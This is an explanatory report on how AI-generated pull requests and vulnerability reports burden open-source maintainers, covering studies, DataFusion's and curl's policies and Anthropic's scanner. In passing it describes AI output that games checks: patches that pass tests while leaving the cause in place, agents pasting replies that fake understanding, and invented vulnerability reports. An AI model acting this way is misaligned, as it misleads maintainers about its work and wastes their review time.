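arXiv's limit of two papers a month protects moderators who spend about a minute on each. A maintainer may need hours to review a pull request, and many open-source projects now ration that time, either by limiting how much a stranger may submit or by asking for some sign of care before anyone reads the code. These rules can also put off honest newcomers, including some who would have become maintainers.

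### Pull requests in 2025

The largest study of the problem, by Afroz and colleagues, covers 294 popular GitHub repositories, where projects keep their code. The researchers collected 1.2 million pull requests and 0.8 million issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 2023 to 2025. They fitted a statistical model to weekly data for each measure from 2023 and 2024, then used it to project 2025. The table compares the actual 2025 results with the projection. One-time contributors are people who submitted exactly one pull request or issue to a repository, and the merge rate is the share of pull requests that maintainers merged.

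| Difference from projection | All contributors | Recurring | One-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | +6.8% | +6.9% | +5.8% |
| Merge rate | −1.1% | −3.5% | −18.2% |

Volume rose modestly, by about 520 pull requests a week, or fewer than two per project. One-time contributors sent only about 25 of these, and nearly all the rest came from people who had submitted before. Some projects grew much faster than others. At Kibana, a program for displaying data, the weekly average rose from 364 in 2024 to 545 in 2025, an increase equal to about a third of the 520.

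The merge rate for one-time contributors fell from about 50% to about 40%, so maintainers merged roughly 28 fewer pull requests from this group a week than projected, although 25 more arrived.

The study has no comparison group, so anything else that changed in 2025 would look like an effect of AI. Some of the 6.8% could be ordinary growth on GitHub, where developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month in January 2023 and more than 90 million by June 2026, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. The researchers also couldn't see who had used AI.

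The researchers treated the start of 2025 as the dividing line because practitioners' complaints clustered in that year, though AI tools spread gradually. As a check, they repeated the analysis with January 2024 as the dividing line. This showed no effect on pull requests, which is reassuring, but it did show effects on issues, so issues were already changing before 2025. The researchers had also predicted that the number of issues would rise in 2025, but it was 8% below the projection. Because the number rebounded towards the end of the year, they suggest that AI tools for writing code matured first and tools for finding bugs came later. That may be right, but they reached this explanation after seeing the result.

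The merge rates are also inconsistent, because the overall rate fell by less than the rate in either group even though the mix of the two groups hardly changed. Each figure comes from a separate projection, so a difference of one or two per cent may mean little. The 18% fall is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't measure quality. Maintainers may have merged less because submissions were worse, but they may also have had less time to help beginners fix them, or have adopted stricter rules.

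### What maintainers call slop

In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular and mature repositories for pull requests with terms such as "slop" or "AI spam" in the title or a label, because maintainers often add these terms to submissions they reject. After removing false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests from 1,074 authors, dated up to the end of July 2026. Of these, 36 were from the last two months of 2025 and 342 were from May 2026.

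All of them came from 76 repositories, two of which accounted for 42%. Transformers, a library for running AI models, had 454, and Click, a toolkit for building command-line programs, had 291.

Most flagged pull requests were small. The median one changed 37 lines in two files, and the median was also two files in a study from before AI coding tools. Two thirds linked to an issue, so they appeared to address something the project had discussed. Only 14% disclosed AI use at the start, and another 2% did after a maintainer asked. Maintainers merged fewer than 1%, but this is weak evidence about generated code in general, because a maintainer who wants to merge something is unlikely to label it slop.

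The search misses projects that don't use these words. DataFusion, for example, labels some submissions "Prolific Author", which would not have matched. It also misses deleted pull requests, and seven disappeared after the researchers collected the data but before they read it. Raskin and colleagues therefore treat their count as a lower bound on what maintainers consider slop.

But some of the flagged work may have been good. Click bans generated contributions, and Transformers doesn't allow them from first-time contributors, so maintainers there can reject sound code for breaking a rule. In 117 cases, the only reason a maintainer gave was that the code looked generated. Authors protested in 4% of cases, but a beginner whose own work was mistaken for a model's may have left without protesting.

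Maintainers themselves estimate that slop is far more common, at 25% of incoming pull requests and 31% in large projects, according to the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*. In the same survey, 59% said they were receiving more contributions since the rise of generative AI. Carter's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* reports that 64% of maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors said AI-assisted contributions had lengthened reviews.

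Respondents estimated these figures from memory, and people with a slop problem may have been more likely to respond. The 234 respondents included both contributors and maintainers, so the results for large projects come from fewer people. But the survey also came out in October 2026, while the data of Afroz and colleagues end in December 2025. Most of the flagged pull requests that Raskin and colleagues found date from after that, so the modest rise of 2025 may have come before the worst of the slop.

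### Apache DataFusion's queue

Apache DataFusion, the database query engine that Lamb helps maintain, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. If most of that rise took six weeks, about 33 more arrived each week than the maintainers merged or closed. The number of people opening their first pull request there each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours, according to Lamb, and some accounts had opened more than 500 across GitHub.

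The project also ran short of computers for the automated tests it ran on every contribution, and on some days the tests took more than seven hours to start. The maintainers moved these tests to the contributors' GitHub accounts, which cut the time for the project's own tests to minutes. The tests now use each contributor's own computing allowance, so someone who sends dozens of pull requests uses much more of it than an honest contributor, who uses only a little.

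People without permission to change the project's code directly may now have only three pull requests open at once. The project also asks that AI agents submit work only with meaningful human oversight. A script identifies prolific authors who probably put little effort into each submission, and the maintainers close these authors' pull requests sooner if they ignore comments or paste in an agent's replies. Lamb had always been reluctant to close pull requests, but came to feel that such contributors were "effectively stealing my attention".

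Lamb has also become more demanding about the pull requests that remain. One began with more than 1,200 lines of changes, and after several revisions the maintainers merged a version with 191. If they had accepted the original because its tests passed, the project would have had about six times as much code to maintain from that change. In another case, different authors sent patches that each fixed one kind of database query but caused wrong results in others. The maintainers stopped accepting them and began to design a general solution.

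Reviewers also consider who submitted a pull request when deciding what to review first. *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026) gives priority to people who use the software, previous contributors, pull requests that other contributors have approved, and accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. Newcomers used to get priority because the project needed people to write code. Code is now plentiful, and reviewing so many newcomers' pull requests had delayed replies to long-standing contributors by weeks.

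The number of open pull requests was still climbing on 1 December. The new rules may have slowed the rise, but the maintainers introduced several within a few months, so it's hard to tell how much each one helped.

### Limits on open pull requests

DataFusion's limit uses a feature that GitHub introduced in June 2026. A project sets how many pull requests someone without write access may have open at once, and anyone who reaches the limit must close one or have one merged before opening another. Drafts don't count toward the limit, but pull requests opened by a person's AI agent do. Maintainers can exempt contributors they trust.

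Contributors now have to decide which of their changes matter most, which used to be the maintainers' job. A limit of three hardly restricts honest newcomers, since few of them have four finished changes waiting. It can also make reviewers more willing to work. A maintainer of the AI project AutoGPT told GitHub that the limit had "helped us want to review pull requests again", although GitHub selected the quote as a testimonial for its own product.

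Unlike arXiv's monthly limit, GitHub's limit applies to the number of pull requests a person has open at once. If a project takes two weeks to decide on each pull request, someone allowed three open at once can submit about six a month. If it decides within a day, the same person can submit 90. A project that closes bad work quickly therefore also has to block people who keep sending it.

The limit also doesn't stop many people from submitting one pull request each. Of the 1,786 flagged pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' data, 1,074 were their author's first, so a limit of three would have stopped well under half. Nor does the limit stop one person from submitting to hundreds of projects, though GitHub was exploring ways to catch this.

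### Disclosure rules

Many projects allow AI-generated code if the contributor discloses it. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of these policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions, 51% required disclosure and 74% required human involvement. Formal policies were more common in the Linux Foundation's survey. *Red Hat Funded a Report* (Rudra, 2026) reports that 35% of projects had a policy permitting AI contributions, and *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that about one in ten banned them.

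Disclosure is popular with maintainers. In a survey by CNCF (2026), a foundation that hosts cloud software projects, more than half of respondents wanted contributors to always disclose AI assistance. Contributors can comply in one sentence, but disclosing can make a reviewer trust a newcomer less.

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with code review experience from 31 countries. They asked how likely respondents were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automated tests. For documentation, 85% said they were likely to accept a person's change and 67% a machine-generated one. For a change that reorganised code without altering what it did, the figures were 52% and 20%. The question about generated code always came second and mentioned human explanation, which may have exaggerated the difference.

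Reviewers have good reason to be more careful with generated code. Tests can easily miss a change in behaviour that the author didn't intend, and a reviewer can't be sure that the person submitting the code has thought about it. But contributors who hide their use of AI avoid the extra questions unless someone notices. Zorz reports that about one contributor in five in the Linux Foundation's survey never mentioned using AI. A disclosure rule lets a maintainer reject someone for hiding AI use without finding a fault in the code, but the maintainer first has to establish that a model wrote it. Moderators on Stack Overflow and editors on Wikipedia have the same difficulty.

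### Asking authors to explain their changes

Projects can instead ask contributors to show that they understand what they are submitting, whoever or whatever wrote it. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 56% of reviewers chose this approach for newcomers suspected of sending one-off AI submissions, making it the most popular response. Thirty-eight percent wanted these newcomers to discuss the problem before sending any code, and only 13% would close a pull request because it appeared to be unedited AI output.

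Such a rule suits an honest newcomer who has done the work. Someone who understands a change might explain it in 15 minutes, while someone who doesn't would need hours to study the code. The old filter relied on that difference in effort, and the reviewers seemed to respond to it. Over 80% said a professional response to feedback, or good evidence of testing, would strongly influence whether they found a newcomer's AI-assisted pull request credible. One respondent wrote, "If they show that care, I will show similar care."

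A language model can also write the explanation. Lamb's review comments often receive what appear to be unedited AI replies within minutes. Afroz and colleagues expect understanding to be harder to fake over several rounds of discussion and revision, but they don't know how soon AI agents will learn to fake it. The discussion also takes up reviewers' time. Three 10-minute exchanges would take a reviewer half an hour before the full review starts, which is still worthwhile if they often avoid a two-hour review of something the project doesn't need.

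The rule can also be hard on some honest people. Raskin and colleagues found that typescript-eslint allows generated code but requires a person to write the description. A newcomer who writes good code but struggles with English may find the description harder to write than the code. People who must discuss an idea first also have to wait for a busy maintainer to answer.

### Reputation and endorsement

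Judging a patch by its author's record saves a maintainer the most time, because it takes only seconds and doesn't require reading the code. It is also the hardest test for newcomers, because they can improve a patch in an evening but must wait for their account to age. Lamb admits that this creates "a chicken-and-egg problem" but trusts that motivated newcomers will find a way.

Some projects automate part of this judgement. Transformers uses a program that flags pull requests from new accounts and from accounts that have copied an unusual number of repositories within a day. Copying that many repositories is evidence of how the person is behaving now, but the check for new accounts applies to every beginner. Hashimoto's Vouch system relies on maintainers' endorsements, so it favours newcomers who already know a maintainer.

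Reviewers seem to give little weight to public profiles as evidence. In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, only 23% of respondents said that an active GitHub profile would strongly influence their view of a newcomer's AI-assisted pull request. Profiles are also becoming easier to fake. Practitioners quoted by Afroz and colleagues suspect people of collecting contributions to improve their CVs, or of building believable profiles to slip malicious code into a project later.

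GitHub next planned to let people exceed the limit on open pull requests automatically if they had an older account, belonged to the right organisation, or had already had a pull request merged in the same project. The last criterion at least rewards work the project has accepted, but it also makes a first accepted change more valuable, which could encourage people to send trivial corrections to qualify.

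### What projects are likely to adopt

Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers to identify possible remedies, then asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely their projects were to adopt each one. The table gives some of the results, with the researchers' estimate of the effort each remedy takes.

| Remedy | Effort for the project | Likely to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter automated tests | Low | 73% |
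| Closing submissions with obvious warning signs, without review | Low | 71% |
| Checking that contributors understand their work | Medium | 67% |
| Requiring disclosure of AI use | Low | 63% |
| Asking for plans or permission before review | Medium | 62% |
| Verified identity or endorsement | High | 39% |
| Finding more people to sort submissions | High | 34% |

Support for a measure depends much more on the effort it requires from the project than on the effort it requires from newcomers. Closing a submission without review takes the project little effort, but the author gets no feedback, and beginners may make mistakes that count as warning signs, such as changing too many files. Finding more people to sort submissions would require no effort from newcomers, yet it had the least support. This is understandable, because a project short of reviewers can't easily spare people to recruit and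 train more.

The enthusiasm for closing submissions that Afroz and colleagues found seems to conflict with Rahman and colleagues' survey, where few reviewers wanted to close newcomers' work. The answers differ partly because Afroz and colleagues asked about faults such as drastic, unapproved rewrites, while Rahman and colleagues asked about submissions that merely appeared to be unedited AI output. Reviewers may also be less patient than they say when hundreds of pull requests are waiting.

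Some maintainers close pull requests without explanation. Raskin and colleagues found 439 flagged cases in which the maintainer gave no reason, 339 of them in Transformers and Click. The researchers suggest fatigue as one possible cause. A careless contributor loses little from a silent rejection, but someone trying to learn doesn't find out what to change.

### The supply of future maintainers

Maintainers used to benefit from helping beginners, even those whose first patch was poor, because some stayed, learned the code and eventually reviewed other people's work. Language models have weakened this incentive because maintainers can now generate simple patches themselves. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, some reviewers said they had stopped writing long educational comments on what looked like unedited AI output. They would still help genuine newcomers who first showed that they understood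 the change.

Beginners are also losing some of the easy tasks they used to learn from, which many projects label "good first issues". Mentors told Afroz and colleagues that people using AI were "monopolizing" the simplest ones. One project had stopped assigning issues to anyone, and another had blocked contributors for the first time in its ten years.

A shortage of maintainers would take years to appear. Suppose a project has ten maintainers, two leave each year, and one in 50 newcomers whose work it merges eventually becomes a maintainer. If it merges work from 100 newcomers a year, two become maintainers and the team stays at ten. If stricter rules reduce the 100 newcomers to 80, an average of only 1.6 become maintainers, and after five years the team is down to eight. Because the queue gets shorter in the first month but the team shrinks over years, people may not connect the loss of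 maintainers with the rules.

No one seems to have measured such a loss. Afroz and colleagues argue that closing projects to newcomers will cause it, but their data can't confirm this. The one-time contributors in their study hadn't returned by the end of 2025, and there is no way to tell how many would have stayed if a maintainer had merged their work.

Rationing could even help produce maintainers if it frees reviewers' time for the newcomers most likely to stay. Lamb plans to concentrate on people who use DataFusion and want to understand it, who probably become maintainers more often than people who send one patch and leave. In the example above, the project would still gain two maintainers a year from 80 newcomers if better mentoring led one in 40 to stay. The danger is that committed and careless beginners can look much the same at first, especially if both have new accounts.

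### When AI-assisted patches help

For some maintainers, AI has made outside contributions more useful. Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, and estimates that about 80% of its pull requests involve AI. The early AI-written fixes that de Icaza found in other people's copies of the code hid symptoms without solving the underlying problem. De Icaza (2026) writes in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* that over the past year, such fixes have mostly come close to what the library needs.

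De Icaza's users used to send bug reports, which might wait for a free evening. Now many send a detailed patch along with the problem. Even a patch that needs more work shows that someone ran into the problem in practice and cared enough to look for a solution. De Icaza runs AI reviews before reading a patch closely, and sometimes finishes the work if the author disappears.

This conflicts with Lamb's experience less than it might seem to. The people de Icaza describes are users with real problems, and Lamb gives users priority for the same reason. At DataFusion, these users share a queue with people who may have asked an agent to find something to fix. Project size probably matters too. In the Linux Foundation's survey, maintainers of large projects reported more slop, and Carter writes that small teams often save time with AI straight away. De Icaza acknowledges that reviewing contributions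 this way is hard when a few maintainers are already overstretched.

De Icaza has also been subject to a strict policy. The Godot game engine project rejected a small bug fix that de Icaza's team had already tested in production, because de Icaza had disclosed using AI. The fix was one of some 60 to 80 improvements the team had made to its own copy of Godot. AI has made it easy to maintain a separate copy, so the team can keep its fixes there, but Godot's other users don't get them.

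## When quality recovers and the load still grows: curl's vulnerability reports

De Icaza found outside contributions more useful as AI tools improved. In early 2026, the vulnerability reports sent to curl's maintainers also improved, from mostly worthless to mostly accurate, but this left the team with more work and under more pressure than ever before. Nearly all the figures come from Daniel Stenberg's blog and weekly emails, so this is largely one person's account. But for years curl has published its reports after closing them, including the false ones, so outsiders can check many of the team's verdicts.

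### Invented reports

Curl started its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities, in April 2019, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). By January 2024, when he wrote *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, it had received 415 reports. The team had confirmed 64 of them, about one in six, as vulnerabilities. Another 77 were informative, typically because they described an ordinary bug. The remaining two thirds were useless, but the team could usually recognise them quickly.

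Language models made useless reports harder to recognise. On the morning of 28 December 2023, curl received a neat report, in good English and with a proposed fix, of a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data. Within nineteen minutes Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the error. He questioned the reporter, received more made-up details, and closed the report that afternoon. He concluded that useless reports are worse when they are better written.

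A report from May 2025 described an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol. It included fake output from a debugging program and blamed a function that didn't exist. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk in which Stenberg told this story and estimated that only one report in 20 or 30 was now real. At the three or four reports a week that curl was getting in September 2025, the team would have found a real vulnerability only once every five to ten weeks.

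The team tried several remedies before it ended the bounty. In May 2025, it began asking reporters whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. The team also banned anyone who sent slop, a policy Stenberg announced in a post that Willison quotes. But a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

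Stenberg suspected people were sending reports for the money. The bounty paid $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Even someone with a 1 in 100 chance of the smallest reward could expect $5 for a few minutes' work, so it made sense to send a report without checking it. Curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. But money can't have been the only motive, because a member of Stenberg's audience said their project had never offered a bounty and still saw a 600% increase in such reports.

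Some AI-assisted findings were already good by then. In autumn 2025, Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible problems found with several AI tools. Stenberg called them "truly awesome findings", and Willison counted 49 completed pull requests that credited the list. Five months earlier, Stenberg had said curl had never received a valid security report made with AI help.

### Better reports, and twice as many

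When curl ended the bounty, it also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a website for vulnerability reports, to GitHub. The team soon regretted the move, partly because it couldn't publish false reports or label them as slop on GitHub, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March. By then the flood had "dried out substantially", Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026).

The number of reports soon rose again, but most were now accurate. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem. The team was confirming 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, about the same share as before the slop, and many more of the others described real bugs. Almost every report showed signs of AI use, and reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025.

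| Period | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to January 2024 | Fewer than 2 a week | 15% |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 3 or 4 a week in September 2025 | About 3–5% |
| March to May 2026 | About 7 a week, then more | 15–16% |
| Several days in October 2026 | About 10 a day | No figure |
| One week in November 2026 | 8 | None |

On some days, many more reports arrive than the averages suggest. On one Thursday in May, curl received 18 within 24 hours, as many as it used to get in two months, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May 2026. In October, he set aside a Saturday to catch up, but about ten new reports a day arrived that weekend and in the days that followed. He wrote in his email of 24 October 2026 that sorting them took most of his week.

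A higher share of valid reports can increase the work even if no more reports arrive, because a real vulnerability takes longer to handle than a false report. Suppose the team needs 4 hours to reject a report and 20 hours to handle a real vulnerability, including the patch and the public advisory. With 4 reports a week, of which 1 in 25 is real, it spends about 19 hours a week. If 1 in 6 is real, the same 4 reports take about 27 hours, and 8 reports take about 53. The team then spends 40 hours per real vulnerability instead of 116, but at 8 reports a week its total workload has nearly tripled.

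In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg describes what this was like in May. He was already working about 50 hours a week on curl, and now spent almost all his days on security reports. For the first time, his wife worried about his working hours, and he worried about his teammates. The team tried to keep pace with new reports because a growing list of possible security holes was a mental burden in itself.

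### Why a better report takes longer to check

A maintainer can sometimes disprove an invented report by searching the code and finding that a function it mentions doesn't exist. An accurate report describes code that does misbehave, so the maintainer has to work out whether an attacker could use the fault and whom it would harm. According to the slides for Stenberg's October talk, higher-quality reports take longer, though the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a problem.

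Stenberg also complains that the reports now run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves, and says a short opening paragraph from a person would help him more. But they often include a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a reporter's job. This saves the team some time, but proving that something goes wrong doesn't prove that it matters for security.

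Duplicate reports have also become more common, as they have on the Linux kernel's security list. A maintainer has to understand two long reports well enough to see that they describe the same flaw, and learns little from the second.

The hardest judgement is whether a bug is a vulnerability. AI tools are still bad at this, though Stenberg notes that human reporters are too. They try strange combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happens, including combinations that nobody is likely to use. In other cases the fault occurs every time, so anyone writing a program that triggered it would notice at once. The maintainers can also find it hard to decide. One Friday in April, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release, then changed his mind and called it "just a bug", according to his email of 18 April 2026.

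Publishing a fix can bring in more reports. Stenberg writes that as soon as curl announces a set of vulnerabilities, researchers use AI to look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code and for gaps in the fixes. The team also has to adapt the fixes to older versions it still supports, which took 55 patches for the October release.

### Forty-five findings in one email

In late October, curl joined OSS Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic uses its models to look for vulnerabilities in open-source projects. On 5 November, the maintainers received an automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. The scanner rated one as medium severity and the rest as low. The team spent the following days working through them "fiercely", and Stenberg published the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

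| The team's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about. A maintainer who trusted the scanner because its other reports were mostly accurate could have made curl less safe.

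The valid share is 11% if we count only vulnerabilities, but 91% if we count every finding that identified a real problem. The team couldn't throw the batch away because most of the findings were real, but the scanner had often misjudged how important they were. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of vulnerability reports had turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% here. Part of this difference arose because the team had recently become stricter about what it accepts as a vulnerability.

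Several findings came with patches. A few of the patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through the report and write the fix. By 18 November, the team had dealt with about 30 of the 41 real problems. It hadn't yet looked at another 23 findings that the scanner had classed as ordinary bugs from the start.

Curl had asked for the scan, and Stenberg thought other people with similar tools would otherwise have found the same problems and reported them separately. Still, he found the problems so minor that he wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if this continued. In the first week of December the scanner sent 25 more, all rated low, and the team postponed them until after its next release, according to his email of 5 December 2026.

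### Why the team can't ignore the reports

When people tell Stenberg to ignore AI-assisted reports, he mainly answers that the flaws are real however they are found, so ignoring them would leave users vulnerable. Attackers can use the same tools to find them. Curl has no legal duty to fix anything, but it has a reputation for security to protect, and some of its developers sell support contracts that depend on that reputation.

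The team also cannot dismiss every minor vulnerability. Curl assigns its own entries in the international catalogue of vulnerabilities, but reporters can appeal. If curl refuses to list a real vulnerability, someone else will, and the team will have to deal with it anyway.

Wikipedia's editors are in a very different position, because they can delete a generated article unread and lose, at worst, a sound article. The best evidence for Stenberg's argument came in October 2026, when curl fixed its first high-severity flaw in three years, which Anthropic had found. Stenberg explained in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that the team considered the flaw serious enough to bring the release forward by a few weeks. The flaw might still be there if curl had followed the advice to ignore AI-assisted reports.

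Users have gained from the other reports too. Curl published 18 vulnerabilities with its June release, a record according to AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security tools. It published 24 with the October release and had another 19 ready for December. That makes 61 across three releases, compared with about 80 in roughly the five years before September 2025. But most of the newly found flaws are minor, and many of the ordinary bugs had never troubled anyone, so each of these reports helps users less than the October report did.

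### How the team adapted

The team first responded to the new flood of vulnerability reports by accepting none in July 2026, while customers with support contracts kept their usual service. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg reports that the maintainers felt relief within days and had time to review waiting pull requests and work on neglected code. No emergency came up, though he couldn't yet rule out that attackers had benefited. The pause also didn't reduce the number of flaws to be found, and reporters could save their findings for August.

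The October surge led curl to make a more lasting change on 26 October, when it switched to public reporting of less serious flaws. Each new report on GitHub gets a tag showing that it awaits assessment, and anyone can comment. A maintainer then replaces the tag with one for medium, low or no severity, and reconsiders if someone makes a convincing objection, according to *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026). Stenberg admits that each report still takes as much work, but he hopes more people will share that work.

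This seems to have happened to some extent. By 21 November 2026, curl had merged code from more than 200 people that year, more than in any earlier year, and five of the newcomers had made at least ten changes each. In an email that day, Stenberg credited the public reports with giving volunteers more places to start, though many also had help from AI. He now spends more time reviewing their patches. If some of these newcomers become maintainers, publishing the reports will have increased curl's review capacity, but for now it has partly replaced one kind of checking with another.

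Public reports also let attackers learn about a flaw before a fix reaches users. The team accepts this risk for flaws below high severity because those flaws do limited damage. A reporter could post a serious flaw publicly by mistake, but Stenberg thinks this is unlikely because researchers almost never understate what they have found.

The team has also raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. It now usually treats far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs, which saves work for the team and for everyone who ships curl. The team can still fix these bugs, but if it misjudges one, people running older versions may never learn that they should update.

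Curl also limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, compared with three at DataFusion. Stenberg suspected that some people sending AI-assisted patches didn't understand them. The limit leaves more time for security work, but it doesn't apply to vulnerability reports.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Stenberg asked other maintainers on the social network Mastodon whether they were seeing more and better reports. People from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they were. He calls the poll unscientific, and maintainers who had seen the increase were probably more likely to answer.

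The best-known count comes from a public ledger of flaws that Anthropic's models have found in open-source software. Much of this work is part of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic has, since April 2026, given selected organisations access to its Mythos model to search important software for vulnerabilities. The security firm VulnCheck reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the ledger had 37,966 findings by early November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

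Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives a fix rate of 0.6%, but this is a poor measure of maintainers' work, because they can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Anthropic had reported another 4,866 flaws to them that weren't yet marked as fixed. Counting only flaws that were fixed or still open, maintainers had therefore fixed about 4%. Even this may be too low, because the ledger can be out of date. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, points out that Anthropic didn't update it between late May and early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

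Much of the delay happens before a report reaches any maintainer. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the number of candidate vulnerabilities at over 29,000, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. The company said the bottleneck was its own staff's capacity to validate findings, so a wealthy AI laboratory had the same shortage as curl's volunteers. VulnCheck argues that OSS Scanner now shifts this validation to maintainers, and curl's experience with the 45 findings supports that.

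Scanning code with AI costs much less than sorting the results. On one of his slides, Stenberg quotes the firm Contrast Security on an AI scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings in a business application. Sorting them would take security engineers 1,780 hours, at half an hour each, and cost about $128,000 before any fixes.

AI can write fixes too, but less reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to repair six serious, complicated vulnerabilities. The models rarely closed every known way to exploit a flaw without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Newer models may do better, and the six flaws were harder than most of those curl receives. But incomplete patches that look finished still create more work for reviewers.

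Most of these unfixed flaws may never hurt anyone. VulnCheck found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. Still, attackers with similar tools can find the same flaws, and even a small share of several thousand could do a lot of harm. Curl fixed most of its November batch within two weeks, but some of its developers work on it full time. Stenberg says the median open-source project has a single maintainer.

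### Why the slop disappeared

Within about two months, curl ended its bounty, changed its reporting platform twice, and began receiving reports from people with much better AI tools. We can't measure how much each change contributed to the slop disappearing, but some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

The change of platform probably had little lasting effect. It may have confused people for a few weeks in February, but the slop didn't return when HackerOne reopened. Ending the bounty gave people less reason to send reports they hadn't checked, which could explain why there was less slop. Stenberg's data from the first days of February suggested that ending the bounty made little difference, though it was too soon to tell. But removing a reward can't easily explain why the number of good reports then rose to record levels.

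Better models could explain both changes, because they invent fewer vulnerabilities and find more real ones. The similar trend in many other projects also suggests this, since those projects didn't all change their rules when curl did. To separate the effect of better models from that of ending bounties, someone would have to compare projects that ended their bounties with similar ones that kept them, and no one seems to have published such a comparison.

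Publicity may have added to the volume. In May, Stenberg wrote that Mythos had found just one vulnerability in curl, and AISLE says this prompted a wave of research by people trying to find more. Curl is unusual in having billions of users and decades of careful testing, so a less thoroughly tested program might get a higher share of serious reports. Curl's later figures are harder to compare with earlier ones because the team has changed where people send reports and what it counts as a vulnerability.

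## Machine help for checkers: tests, formal proofs and AI reviewers

When Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 findings in one email, the maintainers spent days working out which ones mattered. A natural response to so much machine-made work is to have machines check more of it. How much time this saves depends on how far people can trust the result. An automatic test needs little trust, because anyone can run it again and get the same answer, but it covers only the cases someone thought to include. A proof checker covers every case of a mathematical statement, but people still have to read the statement and agree with it. An AI reviewer can comment on almost anything, including whether a change is a good idea, but nobody can confirm its opinion without redoing much of the review.

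### What a passing test establishes

A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose an online shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and someone submits code that gives it only on orders above £50. Tests with orders of £40 and £60 both pass. Only a test with an order of exactly £50 exposes the mistake, and someone has to think of writing it.

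Contributors often write the tests along with the code. If a language model misreads "free delivery on orders of £50 or more" as "more than £50", it may also write a test that requires a delivery charge on a £50 order, and the wrong code will pass. Rahman and colleagues point out that a generated pull request can come with generated tests and a polished description, yet leave reviewers unsure how the code handles unusual cases and who will maintain it.

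AI agents can also run a project's tests and revise their code until it passes. Stricter tests were the most popular remedy among the practitioners Afroz and colleagues surveyed. Such tests keep out broken code and take up almost none of reviewers' time, though DataFusion found that they use considerable computing. But they will stop fewer bad submissions as agents get better at passing them.

Tests can't establish that a project wants the change. The shop's owner might be about to abolish free delivery, or another part of the program might already apply the rule. Lamb still sees a lot of generated code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or one that nobody has, though he says pull requests written by people often have the same faults. In a study of 19,450 comments on 3,177 pull requests by AI agents, cited by Rahman and colleagues, reviewers frequently commented on documentation,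 structure, style, testing and security, as well as on whether the code worked. Another study they cite, of 278,790 review conversations, found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human code.

A working demonstration of a bug is a test that the current code fails. It shows that the fault is real under the conditions the reporter chose, so it rules out reports like the one about a bug in a function that curl didn't have. The maintainer still has to decide, as curl's maintainers did, whether those conditions occur in practice.

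The demonstration can then help to check a fix, because the program should fail before the fix and work afterwards. But a patch may handle only the demonstrated case. If a program crashes on an empty file because it miscounts lines, a patch that skips empty files stops the crash but leaves the miscounting in place. Rerunning the demonstration will not reveal this, though a maintainer who reads the patch may see it at once.

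Tests help reviewers more if people can read them. The DataFusion change that shrank from over 1,200 lines to 191 originally had tests that were hard to verify. Lamb merged it after the tests clearly showed how the program's behaviour would change, so a reviewer could judge whether the change was right for the project.

### What a proof checker leaves for people to read

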